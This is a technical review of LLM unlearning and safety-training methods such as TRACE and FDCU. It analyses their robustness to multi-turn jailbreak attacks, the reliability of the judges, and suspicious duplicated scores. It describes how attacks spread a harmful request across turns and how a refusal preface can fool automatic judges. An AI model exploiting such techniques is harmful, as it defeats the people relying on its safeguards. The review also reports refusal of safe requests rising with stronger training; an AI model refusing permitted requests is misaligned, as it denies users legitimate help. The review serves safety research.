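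On WMDP and RWKU, SAGO preserved substantially more ability than earlier methods at a similar level of forgetting. It has to compute and store separate gradients for the two tasks, so training takes more computation and memory.

### Restricting which parameters can change

In *Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure for Robust LLM Safety Alignment*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) restrict the update to each parameter to protect general ability and to ensure that harmful knowledge is removed, not just suppressed. They argue that ordinary unlearning turns parameters that previously had no part in a harmful answer into suppressors but leaves the knowledge in the model, so a little retraining disables the suppressors and brings the knowledge back.

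Their method, FDCU, multiplies each parameter's forget gradient by two factors:

$$\frac{1}{1+50f}\times\frac{1}{1+20h}$$

Here $f$ is the parameter's Fisher information, rescaled. This is the average squared gradient of the log-probability of the retained text, so it is large for parameters to which that text is sensitive. The value of $h$ depends on the parameter's contribution to the harmful answer:

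$$A=\theta\,\frac{\partial\log p(y\mid x)}{\partial\theta}$$

This is roughly the amount by which the answer's log-probability would fall if the parameter became zero. A parameter of 0.5 with a gradient of 0.2 contributes 0.1. If $A$ is positive, $h$ is 0 and the second factor has no effect. Otherwise $h$ is 1 and the factor is 1/21, which reduces the gradient to about 5% of its size, although the researchers describe this as strictly prohibiting the change.

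They tested the two masks separately on Qwen 2.5 3B. Refusal is the percentage of answers to jailbreak prompts that contained refusal words. The retraining used part of the forget set.

| Version | Refusal after unlearning | Refusal after retraining | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 62.9 | 54.8 | 59.1 |
| Both masks | 91.0 | 88.6 | 58.3 |
| Without the Fisher mask | 84.7 | 83.4 | 55.7 |
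| Without the suppressor mask | 90.5 | 81.2 | 58.5 |
| Random mask | 82.1 | 79.6 | 56.8 |

The Fisher mask protects general ability, and the suppressor mask mainly makes refusal survive retraining. The random mask did worse on every measure than the two masks together, so making smaller changes doesn't fully explain the benefit. FDCU's advantage over other recent methods is small. On Llama 3 8B, it reached 93.9% refusal and 65.8% on MMLU, while CIR, which removes common features of the model's representations before computing the update, reached 93.0% and 65.5%.

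FDCU still needs a retain set to calculate $f$. A parameter that matters only for text outside that set has an $f$ near zero, so the Fisher mask does not protect it.

### Using the rest of the forget set

Some developers have no suitable retain set, perhaps because privacy law prevents them from keeping the original data. CALIBURN avoids the need for one by gradually weakening the unlearning updates on each token. Lee and colleagues' Direct Token Optimization (DTO) instead splits each sequence that the model is supposed to forget, unlearning some tokens and using the others as a small retain set.

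To choose the tokens, DTO divides a sequence into a prefix and a suffix, which is normally the last quarter. It replaces one prefix token at a time with a meaningless symbol and measures how much the log-probability of the suffix falls:

$$\Delta_r=\sum_{t\in\text{suffix}}\left[\log p(x_t\mid x_{<t})-\log p(x_t\mid \tilde{x}_{<t})\right]$$

Here $\tilde{x}$ is the sequence with token $r$ replaced. A high score means the token helps to trigger the rest of the memorised text. DTO applies gradient ascent to the highest-scoring tokens, usually 20% of the sequence. For the other tokens, it minimises the divergence from the original model's predictions. It alternates between these two steps and removes the part of the unlearning gradient that conflicts with the gradient of the divergence.

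The table shows the results for Llama 2 7B on TOFU. Ability is the 0-to-1 score described earlier, which was about 0.63 before unlearning. The p-value comes from a statistical test comparing the unlearned model with one never trained on the forgotten authors, and a value above 0.05 counts as success.

| Authors forgotten | Ability, no divergence term | Ability, full DTO | p-value, no divergence term | p-value, full DTO |
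|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| 5% | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.002 | 0.09 |
| 10% | 0.16 | 0.45 | 0.000004 | 0.0004 |

The non-target tokens clearly help when there is more to forget, but they are a poor substitute for a real retain set. The model loses about 30% of its ability in the two larger tasks, and in the largest it still fails the test for forgetting. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that forgetting 10% of the authors is difficult without retained data.

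DTO can also protect information it should remove, because it selects tokens only from the prefix and preserves the whole suffix. In "Bahraini author Aysha Al-Hashim predominantly wrote in the genre of Love Inspired", the genre falls in the last quarter, within the suffix, so the divergence term would train the model to keep predicting "Love Inspired" from the words before it. For another author whose genre was in the suffix, DTO selected the author's name and "celebrated".

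This may explain the results on a Harry Potter book. Without the divergence term, DTO cut the model's score for verbatim recall from 99.7 to 19.3 and its score for knowledge of the story from 45.9 to 22.8. With the term, the scores were 88.4 and 46.2, so the model had forgotten very little. The same problem would probably arise with harmful advice. In the answer about the sister's diary, DTO would protect most of the plan, including the instruction to put the diary back at the same angle.

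### A penalty on the gradient's length

TRACE's penalty on the length of its gradient, which replaces a retain set, comes from image recognition, where Zhao, Zhang and Hu (2022), in *Penalizing Gradient Norm for Efficiently Improving Generalization in Deep Learning*, used it to help models classify new images. The penalised loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pen}}=\mathcal{L}+\mu\,\lVert g\rVert,\qquad g=\nabla\mathcal{L}$$

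A short gradient means that the loss changes little as the parameters move, so the penalty steers training towards flat regions. Following it requires the gradient of the gradient's length. Since $\lVert g\rVert=\sqrt{g^\top g}$, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla\lVert g\rVert=H\hat g,\qquad \hat g=\frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert}$$

The matrix $H$, called the Hessian, contains the second derivatives of the loss for every pair of parameters. For a model with 8 billion parameters it has about $6.4\times10^{19}$ entries, far too many to compute. But the calculation needs only the product $H\hat g$, which is the rate at which the gradient changes along its own direction. A second gradient, taken a short distance $\xi$ away, gives a good estimate:

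$$g^+=\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta+\xi\hat g)\approx g+\xi H\hat g$$

Rearranging this gives $H\hat g\approx(g^+-g)/\xi$. Substituting it into the gradient of the penalised loss gives

$$\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{pen}}\approx g+\frac{\mu}{\xi}(g^+-g)=(1-\alpha)g+\alpha g^+,\qquad \alpha=\frac{\mu}{\xi}$$

Each training step computes the gradient at the current parameters, moves the parameters a distance $\xi$ in the direction that increases the loss, and computes the gradient again. It then moves the parameters back and updates them with a weighted average of the two gradients. TRACE keeps its token weights, selected positions and erasure targets fixed for both calculations, so both gradients are of the same loss function.

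For example, the loss $5a^2+\tfrac12b^2$ is ten times as curved in $a$ as in $b$, and its gradient at $a=0.1$ and $b=1$ is (1, 1). With $\xi$ at 0.05, the second gradient is about (1.35, 1.04). With $\alpha$ at 0.9, TRACE's normal value, the average is about (1.32, 1.03). The step is now larger in $a$, the more steeply curved direction, where the gradient's length can fall fastest.

If $\alpha$ is 1, only the second gradient is used, and the method is sharpness-aware minimisation, which Foret and colleagues published in 2021. Zhao, Zhang and Hu found that an intermediate mixture worked better. In one test on small photographs, the error rate of a standard network was 3.53% with ordinary training, 2.78% with sharpness-aware minimisation and 2.52% with their penalty. They recommended an $\alpha$ of 0.8 and a radius of 0.05 or 0.1. When they raised $\alpha$ to 2, the gradient's length dropped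 almost to zero soon after training began but the error rate rose, so a short gradient does not guarantee a good model.

The second gradient roughly doubles the computation needed for ordinary training. *Layer-wise Adaptive Gradient Norm Penalizing Method for Efficient and Accurate Deep Learning* (2025) reduces the added computation by applying the penalty to only a few layers. In TRACE, the penalty raised training time on Llama 3.1 8B by 43%, from 2.09 to 2.98 hours. Training time did not double, presumably because the frozen scoring models run only once per step. A retain loss would have taken less time, at 2.42 hours in total.

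### Why a short gradient might preserve ability

Li and colleagues justify the penalty with a bound on how much a gradient step can change the model's outputs. An ordinary step with gradient $g$ and learning rate $\eta$ moves the parameters a distance of $\eta\lVert g\rVert$. If an output on some harmless request changes by at most $K$ per unit of distance, the step changes that output by at most $K\eta\lVert g\rVert$. Reducing the gradient's norm therefore lowers the bound on damage to that output.

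The bound is correct but only weakly supports the method, because the penalty need not shorten the current step. In the example above, the penalty makes the step about 18% longer, and the gradient becomes shorter only later, if training reaches a flatter region.

The bound also assumes plain gradient descent, whereas TRACE trains with AdamW, which divides each parameter's average recent gradient by the typical size of its recent gradients. The steps would therefore be almost the same length if all the gradients were a hundred times smaller. The first step moves nearly every parameter by the full learning rate, $10^{-5}$, whatever the size of its gradient. Across 8 billion parameters, that is a distance of about 0.9, or 18 times the radius at which TRACE takes its second gradient. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the bound doesn't cover AdamW and rely on experiments for the effect on general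 ability.

Some evidence suggests that the penalty can interact badly with such optimisers. In *When Will Gradient Regularization Be Harmful?*, Zhao, Zhang and Hu (2024) trained image models with Adam, a close relative of AdamW. With warm-up, the common practice of raising the learning rate gradually at the start of training, the penalty increased the largest model's error on one dataset from 10.83% to 12.36%. Without warm-up, it reduced the error from 18.72% to 16.11%. They think the penalty makes early gradients shrink too fast, which makes the optimiser's step sizes erratic. TRACE uses no warm-up, so this failure probably doesn't affect it.

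A more basic problem is that the penalty uses no harmless examples. It depends on the length of the safety gradient, which doesn't show whether a step will harm ordinary text. In the earlier two-parameter example, the steps (−1, 2) and (1, −2) are equally long, but one helps the retained text and the other harms it.

Flatness should protect the new behaviour more than the old abilities. In a flat region of the safety loss, later changes to the parameters barely weaken refusal. Fan and colleagues therefore used sharpness-aware minimisation in 2025 to make unlearning resist retraining. There is no equally direct reason for flatness to preserve a model's knowledge of law or chemistry.

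### The comparison with a retain set

The case for the penalty therefore depends on the experiments, and the results on Llama 3.1 8B are fairly encouraging. The table compares three versions of TRACE by the average success rate of the seven conversational attacks.

| Version | Attack success | MMLU | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 59.87 | 67.81 | 79.12 |
| TRACE without protection | 20.89 | 65.42 | 75.36 |
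| TRACE with a retain loss | 36.50 | 66.08 | 77.15 |
| TRACE with the penalty | 27.14 | 66.71 | 78.27 |

Without protection, the model scores 2.39 points below the original on MMLU and 3.76 points below it on HellaSwag. The penalty reduces these losses to 1.10 and 0.85 points, but it leaves the model less safe than the unprotected version, which has the lowest attack success of all. The retain loss does worse than the penalty on all three measures.

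This result favors the penalty, but it is weak evidence about retain sets in general. Li and colleagues tried only one set, which had 400 examples from Alpaca, a collection of simple instructions and answers. They trained on it with cross-entropy, and imitating those answers may have changed the model in ways that a divergence term would have avoided. They also tuned the penalty's settings on the same benchmarks. The same kind of retain loss seemed to work well with W-DOOR, which lost only 0.23 points on MMLU and 0.37 on HellaSwag. But W-DOOR hardly reduced attack success on this model, so there may have been little damage to prevent.

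Li and colleagues left out two simpler alternatives. One is gradient clipping, which shortens any gradient above a fixed length and adds almost no computation. They clipped gradients at a length of 1 for the methods they compared with TRACE, but not for TRACE itself. Some of the damage in the unprotected version could therefore come from a few very large gradients, which clipping would have shortened.

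The other way to keep general ability is to train less. An unprotected run that stopped when attack success had fallen to 27% might have kept as much ability as the penalised one. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell whether the penalty protects general ability or just weakens the safety training.

### An odd response to the radius

Li and colleagues also varied the radius $\xi$ with $\alpha$ fixed at 0.9. The penalty's coefficient is $\alpha\xi$, so a larger radius also strengthens the penalty.

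| $\xi$ | Attack success | MMLU | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no penalty) | 20.89 | 65.42 | 75.36 |
| 0.01 | 31.32 | 67.63 | 78.98 |
| 0.02 | 29.44 | 67.56 | 78.80 |
| 0.05 | 27.14 | 66.71 | 78.27 |
| 0.1 | 25.61 | 66.49 | 78.02 |
| 0.2 | 23.63 | 66.16 | 77.81 |

The penalty with the smallest radius restores nearly all of the lost ability on both benchmarks. Each further increase in the radius reduces ability somewhat but also makes attacks less successful. The model also refuses harmless requests more often as the radius grows.

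The trend from 0.01 upwards makes sense if flatness mainly protects refusal. A larger radius trains the model to keep the safety loss low over a wider region around its parameters, which should make refusal more robust and more general. Ability would then fall for the same reason it falls in other strong safety training. On this reading, the radius controls how thoroughly the model learns to refuse, and calling it a retention penalty is misleading.

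The jump between 0 and 0.01 is harder to explain. As the radius shrinks, the second gradient approaches the first, so a very small radius should give almost the same result as a radius of zero. Li and colleagues point out that this holds for a single gradient, but that small differences can add up over 2,000 steps. The best radius could also be below 0.01, with the benefit disappearing closer to zero.

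Numerical precision makes the jump even more puzzling. A move of 0.01 spread over 8 billion parameters changes a typical parameter by about $10^{-7}$. Li and colleagues trained in a 16-bit format, where the gap between neighbouring values is about 500 times larger than that change for a parameter near 0.01. Rounding could erase much of the move unless the gradient is concentrated in relatively few parameters. Zhao, Zhang and Hu had warned in 2022 that too small a radius makes the estimate inaccurate.

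The MMLU scores would also fit a simpler account, in which the penalty only trades safety for ability at a constant rate. Between radii of 0.01 and 0.2, each one-point reduction in attack success comes with a loss of about 0.19 points on MMLU and 0.15 on HellaSwag. Extending those trends to the unprotected model's attack success predicts scores of about 65.6 on MMLU and 77.4 on HellaSwag. The model's actual MMLU score, 65.42, is close to the prediction. Its HellaSwag score is about two points lower than predicted, which is the best sign in these results that the penalty prevents some damage outright. Runs with a radius of 0.001, or with the second gradient computed but given no weight, would show whether the jump comes from the penalty or from some other difference between the runs.

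## October 2026: attack success in conversations after training on single requests

Models that refuse a harmful request often help when the user spreads it over several messages. Someone who wants to read a sister's diary might first ask when schools finish for the day, then how people notice that a drawer has been opened, and then how to put something back unnoticed. The 400 training examples for TRACE contain only single requests, but Li and colleagues tested TRACE mainly on conversations.

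### Seven attacks on five models

They trained five open-weight chat models with 1 to 27 billion parameters and ran seven published attacks against each, with 4,083 test items in all. Two of the attacks, MHJ and SafeDialBench, replay fixed messages. The other five are adaptive and are conducted by WizardLM-2-8x22B, an open model from 2024. Most conversations last three to ten turns, but X-Teaming plans its approach and adapts it over about 70 turns.

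GPT-4o-mini judged six of the seven attacks. It saw the whole conversation but not the name of the training method, and counted a reply as a success for the attacker if it gave specific, practical help towards the harmful goal. A HarmBench classifier judged the seventh attack, MHJ, which uses messages written by human testers. An attack succeeded if any turn did, even if the model refused later. The averages weight each attack equally, so Crescendo's 150 conversations count as much as SafeDialBench's 2,037.

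The seven baselines used the same 400 training examples. They were cross-entropy on the refusals, DPO, two variants of DPO that reweight its loss (B-DPO and Uni-DPO), DOOR, W-DOOR, and X-Boundary, which acts on the model's internal representations. The table gives attack success in per cent, averaged over the seven attacks except in the last column.

| Model | Before training | Best baseline | TRACE | TRACE, X-Teaming only |
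|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 62.26 | 53.13 (W-DOOR) | 26.55 | 44.65 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.87 | 58.91 (DPO) | 27.14 | 33.96 |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 56.45 | 49.90 (W-DOOR) | 27.31 | 76.73 |
| Qwen-3.5-27B | unclear | 42.76 (W-DOOR) | 29.49 | 63.52 |
| Qwen-3.6-27B | 47.14 | 54.68 (X-Boundary) | 34.43 | 50.94 |
| Average | – | 51.88 | 28.98 | 53.96 |

TRACE had the lowest attack success rate of any training method in all 35 combinations of model and attack. It did worst against X-Teaming, which still succeeded more than three quarters of the time on Qwen-3.5-9B.

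On Qwen-3.6-27B, every baseline made the model less safe, so TRACE is better compared with the untrained model. It lowered that model's average attack success rate by about 13 points. Nearly all of the drop came from X-Teaming, MHJ and ActorAttack. The rate fell only from 32.22% to 30.89% on RACE and from 17.87% to 16.15% on SafeDialBench.

Li and colleagues also tried two single-message attacks, GCG and AutoDAN, using prompts that Zhao and colleagues had released with DOOR. Against TRACE, GCG succeeded at most 3.27% of the time and AutoDAN at most 0.25%. Searching for new prompts against each trained model would have been a harder test.

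### From single requests to conversations

A model can have a low training loss on single requests and still be unsafe in conversation. Li and colleagues prove this with two hypothetical models that respond identically to every training request and so have the same loss. In any longer conversation, one always gives safe replies and the other always gives unsafe ones. Small risks also add up over a conversation. A model with a 5% chance of failing at each turn has a 40% chance of failing at least once in ten turns.

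They therefore looked for extra conditions under which the training would carry over. Their theorem concerns critical positions, where the next token could make a reply unsafe. Adding up the original model's probabilities of unsafe tokens at all the critical positions in a conversation, and averaging over conversations, gives a risk budget $B$. The expected number of unsafe replies $R$ from the trained model then satisfies

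$$R\le\left[1-\rho\left(1-e^{2\varepsilon-\Delta}\right)\right]B+L$$

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| $\rho$, coverage | Share of the budget at positions that have a counterpart in a rejected training response where training worked | 0.8 |
| $\Delta$, suppression | Training divided the probability of unsafe tokens at the counterpart by at least $e^\Delta$ | 3 |
| $\varepsilon$, transfer slack | That probability differs between a position and its counterpart by a factor of at most $e^\varepsilon$, both before and after training | 0.5 |
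| $L$, leakage | Total increase in the probability of unsafe tokens at positions without coverage | 0 |

Suppose the original model gives unsafe tokens a probability of 0.30 at one covered position in a conversation. With the example values, the probability at its training counterpart is at most 0.30 × 1.65, or 0.49. Training divides this by about 20, which leaves at most 0.025. The trained model's probability at the original position in the conversation is then at most 0.025 × 1.65, or 0.041. The slack counts twice because it applies both when moving from the conversation to the training example and when moving back.

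The covered 80% of the budget therefore shrinks to about 11% of the original total. The other 20% is unchanged, so about 31% remains. Stronger suppression could not bring the total below 20%, and a slack of 1.5 would cancel the benefit.

Li and colleagues estimate none of these quantities, and there is a tradeoff between high coverage and small slack. If a position has a counterpart only when the partial reply matches a training response word for word, the slack may be small but the coverage will be tiny. Allowing any half-finished harmful answer to be a counterpart makes both much larger.

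A second theorem links suppression to the erasure loss and shows that suppression is limited by the share of the unsafe probability on the rejected token and its listed alternatives. If they hold 90% of it at some position, the theorem can guarantee at most a tenfold reduction there.

The budget can also exceed the number of turns. A five-turn conversation with 100 critical positions, each with an unsafe probability of 0.1, has a budget of 10. Keeping 31% of it still allows for 3.1 unsafe replies, which puts no useful limit on the chance of at least one. The budget also covers the conversations that the trained model reaches, which may differ from those the original model would reach. A 69% cut in the budget is therefore not a 69% cut in the original model's risk.

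The experiments also differ from the theorem in that the tested models always wrote their most likely token. If training cuts an unsafe token's probability from 0.9 to 0.6, the model will still write it every time.

Other work gives mixed evidence on how well safety carries over from single requests to conversations. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026) tested models that handle both text and images. Two 3-billion-parameter versions trained on single requests scored about 73 on safety in single-turn tests, but only 27 and 24 in conversations. *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction*, which introduced the STAR attack, attributes many failures to how context develops over a conversation rather than to weaknesses in isolated prompts. If so, the slack in the theorem would be large. By contrast, Li and colleagues cite a 2025 finding that varying a single-turn attack recovers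 much of the advantage of a multi-turn attack.

TRACE's baselines support the pessimistic view. On Llama, five of the seven had higher average attack success than the untrained model, although all seven were trained on the same examples as TRACE. If training on single requests does carry over to conversations, the effect must depend heavily on the loss function.

### Advantages TRACE had over the baselines

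Li and colleagues tuned TRACE on these same benchmarks with Llama-3.1-8B. They ran B-DPO, Uni-DPO and X-Boundary with default settings, and DOOR and W-DOOR with settings their developers had chosen for other models. The tuning probably exaggerates TRACE's lead on Llama but doesn't explain all of it, since neighbouring values of the discount, $k$ and the penalty's radius still gave averages between about 26% and 39%. The other four models are a fairer test because they mostly reused the Llama settings.

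Default settings can seriously handicap a baseline. In *ShallowDefend* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the baselines needed different configurations on Qwen3-8B than the ones that had worked on Llama.

DOOR and W-DOOR may have performed below their potential in the rerun. In Zhao and colleagues' tests on Llama 3 8B, both methods cut GCG's success rate from 30.7% to 9.3%. In the rerun on Llama-3.1-8B, the rate rose from 18.59% to 23.92% with DOOR and 25.88% with W-DOOR. This may be because the shared training examples lack refusals that follow a harmful opening, which were an important part of the original DOOR. Li and colleagues describe their version as training on the safe responses, and it is unclear whether their code added the openings.

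W-DOOR was also handicapped on the two 27-billion-parameter models because its code used the original model as both scorers, which made all the token weights equal, and switched off the retain loss. Those results therefore can't show whether TRACE's weights are better than W-DOOR's. Even in this reduced form, W-DOOR came closer to TRACE on Qwen-3.5-27B than the best baseline did on any other model.

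Li and colleagues also clipped gradients only for the baselines. This is unlikely to explain a gap of 20 or 30 points, because AdamW adjusts for the overall size of the gradients, but nobody has checked. The retain loss, which received 80% of the weight in DOOR and W-DOOR, is a more plausible cause of weak safety training. It can't be the whole explanation, because TRACE with a similar retain loss still averaged 36.50% on Llama, against 59.28% for W-DOOR.

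### Repeated and impossible scores

Some of the published scores look like copying errors. In the October text, the original Qwen-3.5-27B has the same success rates as the original Llama-3.1-8B on all seven attacks. W-DOOR's scores on Qwen-3.6-27B match its scores on Llama for six of the seven. B-DPO, Uni-DPO and X-Boundary each have the same MHJ score on Gemma as on Qwen-3.5-9B. On GCG, B-DPO scores 15.70% and Uni-DPO 15.32% on all three smaller models.

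Other scores match only after the decimal point. These are X-Boundary's results on three of the attacks:

| Attack | Gemma-3-1B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 48.97 | 63.97 | 58.97 |
| MHJ | 56.48 | 65.48 | 56.48 |
| SafeDialBench | 56.94 | 46.94 | 26.94 |

Separate experiments would almost never produce this pattern. Similarly, cross-entropy, DPO and DOOR all score exactly ten points lower against Crescendo on Qwen-3.5-27B than on Qwen-3.5-9B.

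The number of test items provides another check. Crescendo and STAR have 150 conversations each, and Li and colleagues say that every score is an average of five runs, so each score should correspond to a whole number of successes out of 750. DPO's STAR score on Gemma is 73.65%, but 552 successes would give 73.60% and 553 would give 73.73%. About half of the 70 baseline scores on these two attacks don't match a whole number of successes. Missing items could explain the mismatches, although Li and colleagues mention missing items only for other attacks.

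TRACE's ten scores on the same attacks all pass this check. Each also equals a whole number of successes out of 150, as a single run would give. An average of five different runs would do so only about a fifth of the time. The five runs used the same training seed, so they may have been near copies. If so, the averages are weak evidence of how much the results would vary if the models were retrained.

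Because of the repeated row, Qwen-3.5-27B has no usable starting score, so these figures don't show how much TRACE or any baseline changed that model. The duplicated scores presumably belong to Llama, because they also appear in Llama's ablation tables. W-DOOR's row for Qwen-3.6-27B is also unusable, though X-Boundary was the best baseline for that model anyway.

The average of 51.88% for the best baselines is less doubtful than the tables as a whole, because on every model except Gemma, the best baseline's scores on Crescendo and STAR are possible given the number of test items. But many other scores are doubtful, so these may not have been the best baselines, and TRACE's exact lead is unknown.

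The fall in attack success after training doesn't depend on the baselines. On the four models with usable starting scores, average attack success fell from 56.4% to 28.9%. If TRACE's own scores are correct, that is still a large improvement for 400 single-turn examples.

### Errors by the judges

An attack counts as successful if the judge flags even one reply, so false alarms matter more in longer conversations. If a judge wrongly flagged 1% of harmless replies, and these errors were independent, it would report a success in about 5% of harmless five-turn conversations and about half of harmless 70-turn conversations. Some of X-Teaming's apparent success could therefore be judge error. The error rate must have been below 1% on Llama, where X-Teaming's reported success rate of 34% implies a false-alarm rate below 0.6% if errors are independent.

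*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found a similar problem with attacks that generate many outputs and count as successful if the judge gives any one of them a positive verdict. In one comparison, the attack that had looked most successful was the least successful after correction for the judge's false alarms.

Li and colleagues' own paper includes a likely false alarm. A user wanted a letter threatening someone called Tom. The model replied that threats of violence were never acceptable and offered to help with a letter about respecting boundaries. GPT-4o-mini classified this as a successful attack, although its explanation described the reply as safe.

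Errors in the opposite direction could favour TRACE. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared automatic judges with human labels on 596 responses and tested whether the judges could be fooled. When general chat models were the judges, adding harmless framing around a harmful text changed their verdicts 57% to 100% of the time, and a single refusal sentence at the front was often enough to do so. A model trained to open with refusals might sometimes refuse and then help, and GPT-4o-mini could miss the harmful part.

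A dedicated classifier misjudged the same framing at most 6.7% of the time, which makes the MHJ results more reassuring. With the HarmBench classifier as judge, TRACE cut attack success from 63.1% to 15.6% on Gemma and from 63.7% to 17.1% on Qwen-3.5-9B. However, MHJ is an easier test in another respect, because its messages are fixed. If the model refuses the second message, the third may continue as though the model had helped.

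The choice of judge can change which model looks safer. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a jailbreak that succeeded against Claude Haiku 24% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 40% of the time according to a rule-based judge. With a ChatGPT judge, the figures were 64% and 36%. TRACE's larger gains appear under both of its judges, so another judge is unlikely to reverse them. A gain of one or two points, as on RACE and SafeDialBench with Qwen-3.6-27B, could easily disappear with another judge.

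### The lack of an independent test

No independent test of TRACE seems to have appeared by early December 2026. A rerun would take fairly little time and compute, since the refusal-ablated scorers are public and training Llama took about three hours on one GPU.

Ma and colleagues provide the closest outside comparison, though they did not test TRACE. They trained every method on the same conversations, half harmful and half ordinary. In their method, the model writes an assessment of what the user wants, commits to a decision such as "comply" or "refuse", and then replies. Reinforcement learning rewards only the last turn, where the attacker asks for the harmful content.

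The table gives MHJ success rates on Llama-3.1-8B from the two papers, in per cent. "Own method" means TRACE in the first column and the better of Ma and colleagues' two versions in the second.

| Training | Single requests (TRACE experiments) | Conversations (Ma and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.0 | 62.0 |
| Cross-entropy on safe replies | 70.4 | 44.9 |
| DPO | 62.0 | 53.3 |
| X-Boundary | 65.5 | 48.0 |
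| Own method | 22.8 | 28.9 |

The two columns are not directly comparable, because Ma and colleagues used GPT-5-mini as the main judge. Still, training on conversations instead of single requests gave cross-entropy and X-Boundary much larger improvements over the untrained model, and DPO a slightly larger one. X-Boundary cut the average share of unsafe answers across five sets of conversations from 40.1% to 13.7%. Its developers had designed it for conversation data, so the TRACE comparison left out the training examples most important to the method.

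Ma and colleagues used only scripted attacks, and X-Boundary did much worse on Qwen3-8B, so their results don't show that conversation data would be enough against an attacker who adapts. They do suggest comparing TRACE with a more demanding baseline, an ordinary method trained on a few hundred conversations.

These tests all assume that the attacker can only send messages. Work from 2026 generally finds that suppressing an output does not reliably stop later fine-tuning from restoring the behaviour (for example, Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*; and the paper on FDCU by Li and colleagues). The TRACE experiments do not test whether fine-tuning restores the behaviour.

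## What the safety gains cost in knowledge, language and willingness to answer

A model that resists attacks is of little use if it has lost much of its knowledge or refuses ordinary requests. TRACE did little damage on the two ability tests that Li and colleagues used. The table gives accuracy in per cent and changes in percentage points.

| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Change | HellaSwag before | HellaSwag after | Change |
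|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 38.70 | 40.06 | +1.36 | 57.23 | 58.88 | +1.65 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.81 | 66.71 | −1.10 | 79.12 | 78.27 | −0.85 |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 78.58 | 78.44 | −0.14 | 78.05 | 76.82 | −1.23 |
| Qwen-3.5-27B | 84.48 | 84.58 | +0.10 | 83.40 | 83.40 | 0.00 |
| Qwen-3.6-27B | 84.50 | 84.31 | −0.19 | 83.41 | 83.55 | +0.14 |

TRACE's largest loss is 1.23 points, and its gains and losses across the five models almost cancel out. Li and colleagues write that TRACE reduces ability less than earlier methods do, but they acknowledge that on Llama it lost more on MMLU than DOOR (0.65 points) and W-DOOR (0.23 points). Only X-Boundary lost more than TRACE there, at 2.73 points. MMLU has about 14,000 test questions, so TRACE's loss amounts to roughly 150 fewer correct answers.

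The gains on Gemma are odd, because training on 400 harmful requests, most of them answered with a one-line refusal, can't have taught the model law or chemistry. Perhaps the training changed how the model divides probability among the four answer letters. If such a change can add 1.36 points, it could also explain a loss of 1.10, so neither figure measures knowledge precisely.

On the two largest models, no method changed either score by more than 0.62 points. Li and colleagues trained only small adapters on these models, for 400 steps, whereas they trained all the parameters of the smaller models for 2,000 steps. The large models' stability is therefore due at least as much to light training as to anything particular to TRACE.

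### Scores that require no writing

The model writes nothing in either test. For MMLU, the scoring program compares the probabilities the model gives to the four answer letters. Suppose a model gives A, the right answer, a probability of 0.50, B 0.20, and C and D 0.10 each. After safety training, it gives "I", the start of a refusal, a probability of 0.97, and the letters fall to 0.015, 0.006, 0.003 and 0.003. A is still the most likely of the four letters, so the program marks the answer correct, even though a user who asked this question would get a refusal.

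HellaSwag detects damage to fluency only where the damage changes the order of the endings it scores. The program adds up the log-probabilities of the tokens in each ending, divides the sum by the ending's length in characters, and picks the ending with the highest result. A 40-character ending with a log-probability of −12 scores −0.30, and a 25-character ending with a log-probability of −10 scores −0.40, so the first is picked. If training lowered both scores by 0.20, the first would still be picked, although the model would now be about 3,000 times less likely to write it. Real damage is seldom so even, and the HellaSwag score did fall by 3.76 points when Li and colleagues trained Llama without the gradient-norm penalty.

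An experiment in *DualOptim+* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows what such tests can miss. The paper's method changes the optimiser, the part of the training program that turns gradients into parameter updates. Optimisers such as AdamW keep running averages of past gradients. DualOptim+ keeps one average shared by the forget and retain losses, plus a separate correction for each. In the experiment, Zhong and colleagues made Llama 3 8B Instruct forget 20 real people, using questions about 20 others as the retain set.

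They did this in two ways, training the model either to answer "I don't know" to questions about the 20 people or to spread its predictions evenly over the vocabulary. They then tested the model on MMLU, on TriviaQA, where it has to produce its own answers to trivia questions, and on the mathematics problems in GSM8K. The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over three runs with different random seeds.

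| Training | MMLU | TriviaQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.59 | 50.93 | 76.12 |
| "I don't know", both losses summed | 62.85 | 7.58 | 74.32 |
| "I don't know", 8-bit DualOptim+ | 64.51 | 17.86 | 75.21 |
| Even predictions, earlier DualOptim | 63.27 | 37.45 | 37.07 |
| Even predictions, DualOptim+ | 64.16 | 28.08 | 73.44 |

In the third row, the MMLU score fell by 0.08 points while the TriviaQA score fell by 33. In the fourth, the mathematics score fell by half while the MMLU score fell by little more than a point. Judged only by MMLU, all four models would have seemed nearly undamaged.

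Zhong and colleagues suspect that the fixed "I don't know" reply interferes with the model's internal representations. A simpler explanation for much of the loss on TriviaQA may be that the model still has the knowledge but has learned to say "I don't know" too readily. MMLU doesn't allow that reply. The two tests cover different facts, though, so their scores can't show which explanation is right.

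### Refusing safe requests

To measure one kind of behaviour that multiple-choice tests can't detect, Li and colleagues gave versions of Llama-3.1-8B the safe questions in XSTest and counted refusals. TRACE's gradient-norm penalty has a default radius $\xi$ of 0.05. All figures are percentages.

| Version | MMLU | Safe XSTest questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 67.81 | 5.48 |
| Cross-entropy on the refusals | 67.52 | 11.22 |
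| DOOR | 67.16 | 5.41 |
| W-DOOR | 67.58 | 11.75 |
| TRACE, $\xi=0.01$ | 67.63 | 12.15 |
| TRACE, $\xi=0.05$ | 66.71 | 17.23 |
| TRACE, $\xi=0.1$ | 66.49 | 22.93 |
| TRACE, $\xi=0.2$ | 66.16 | 47.52 |

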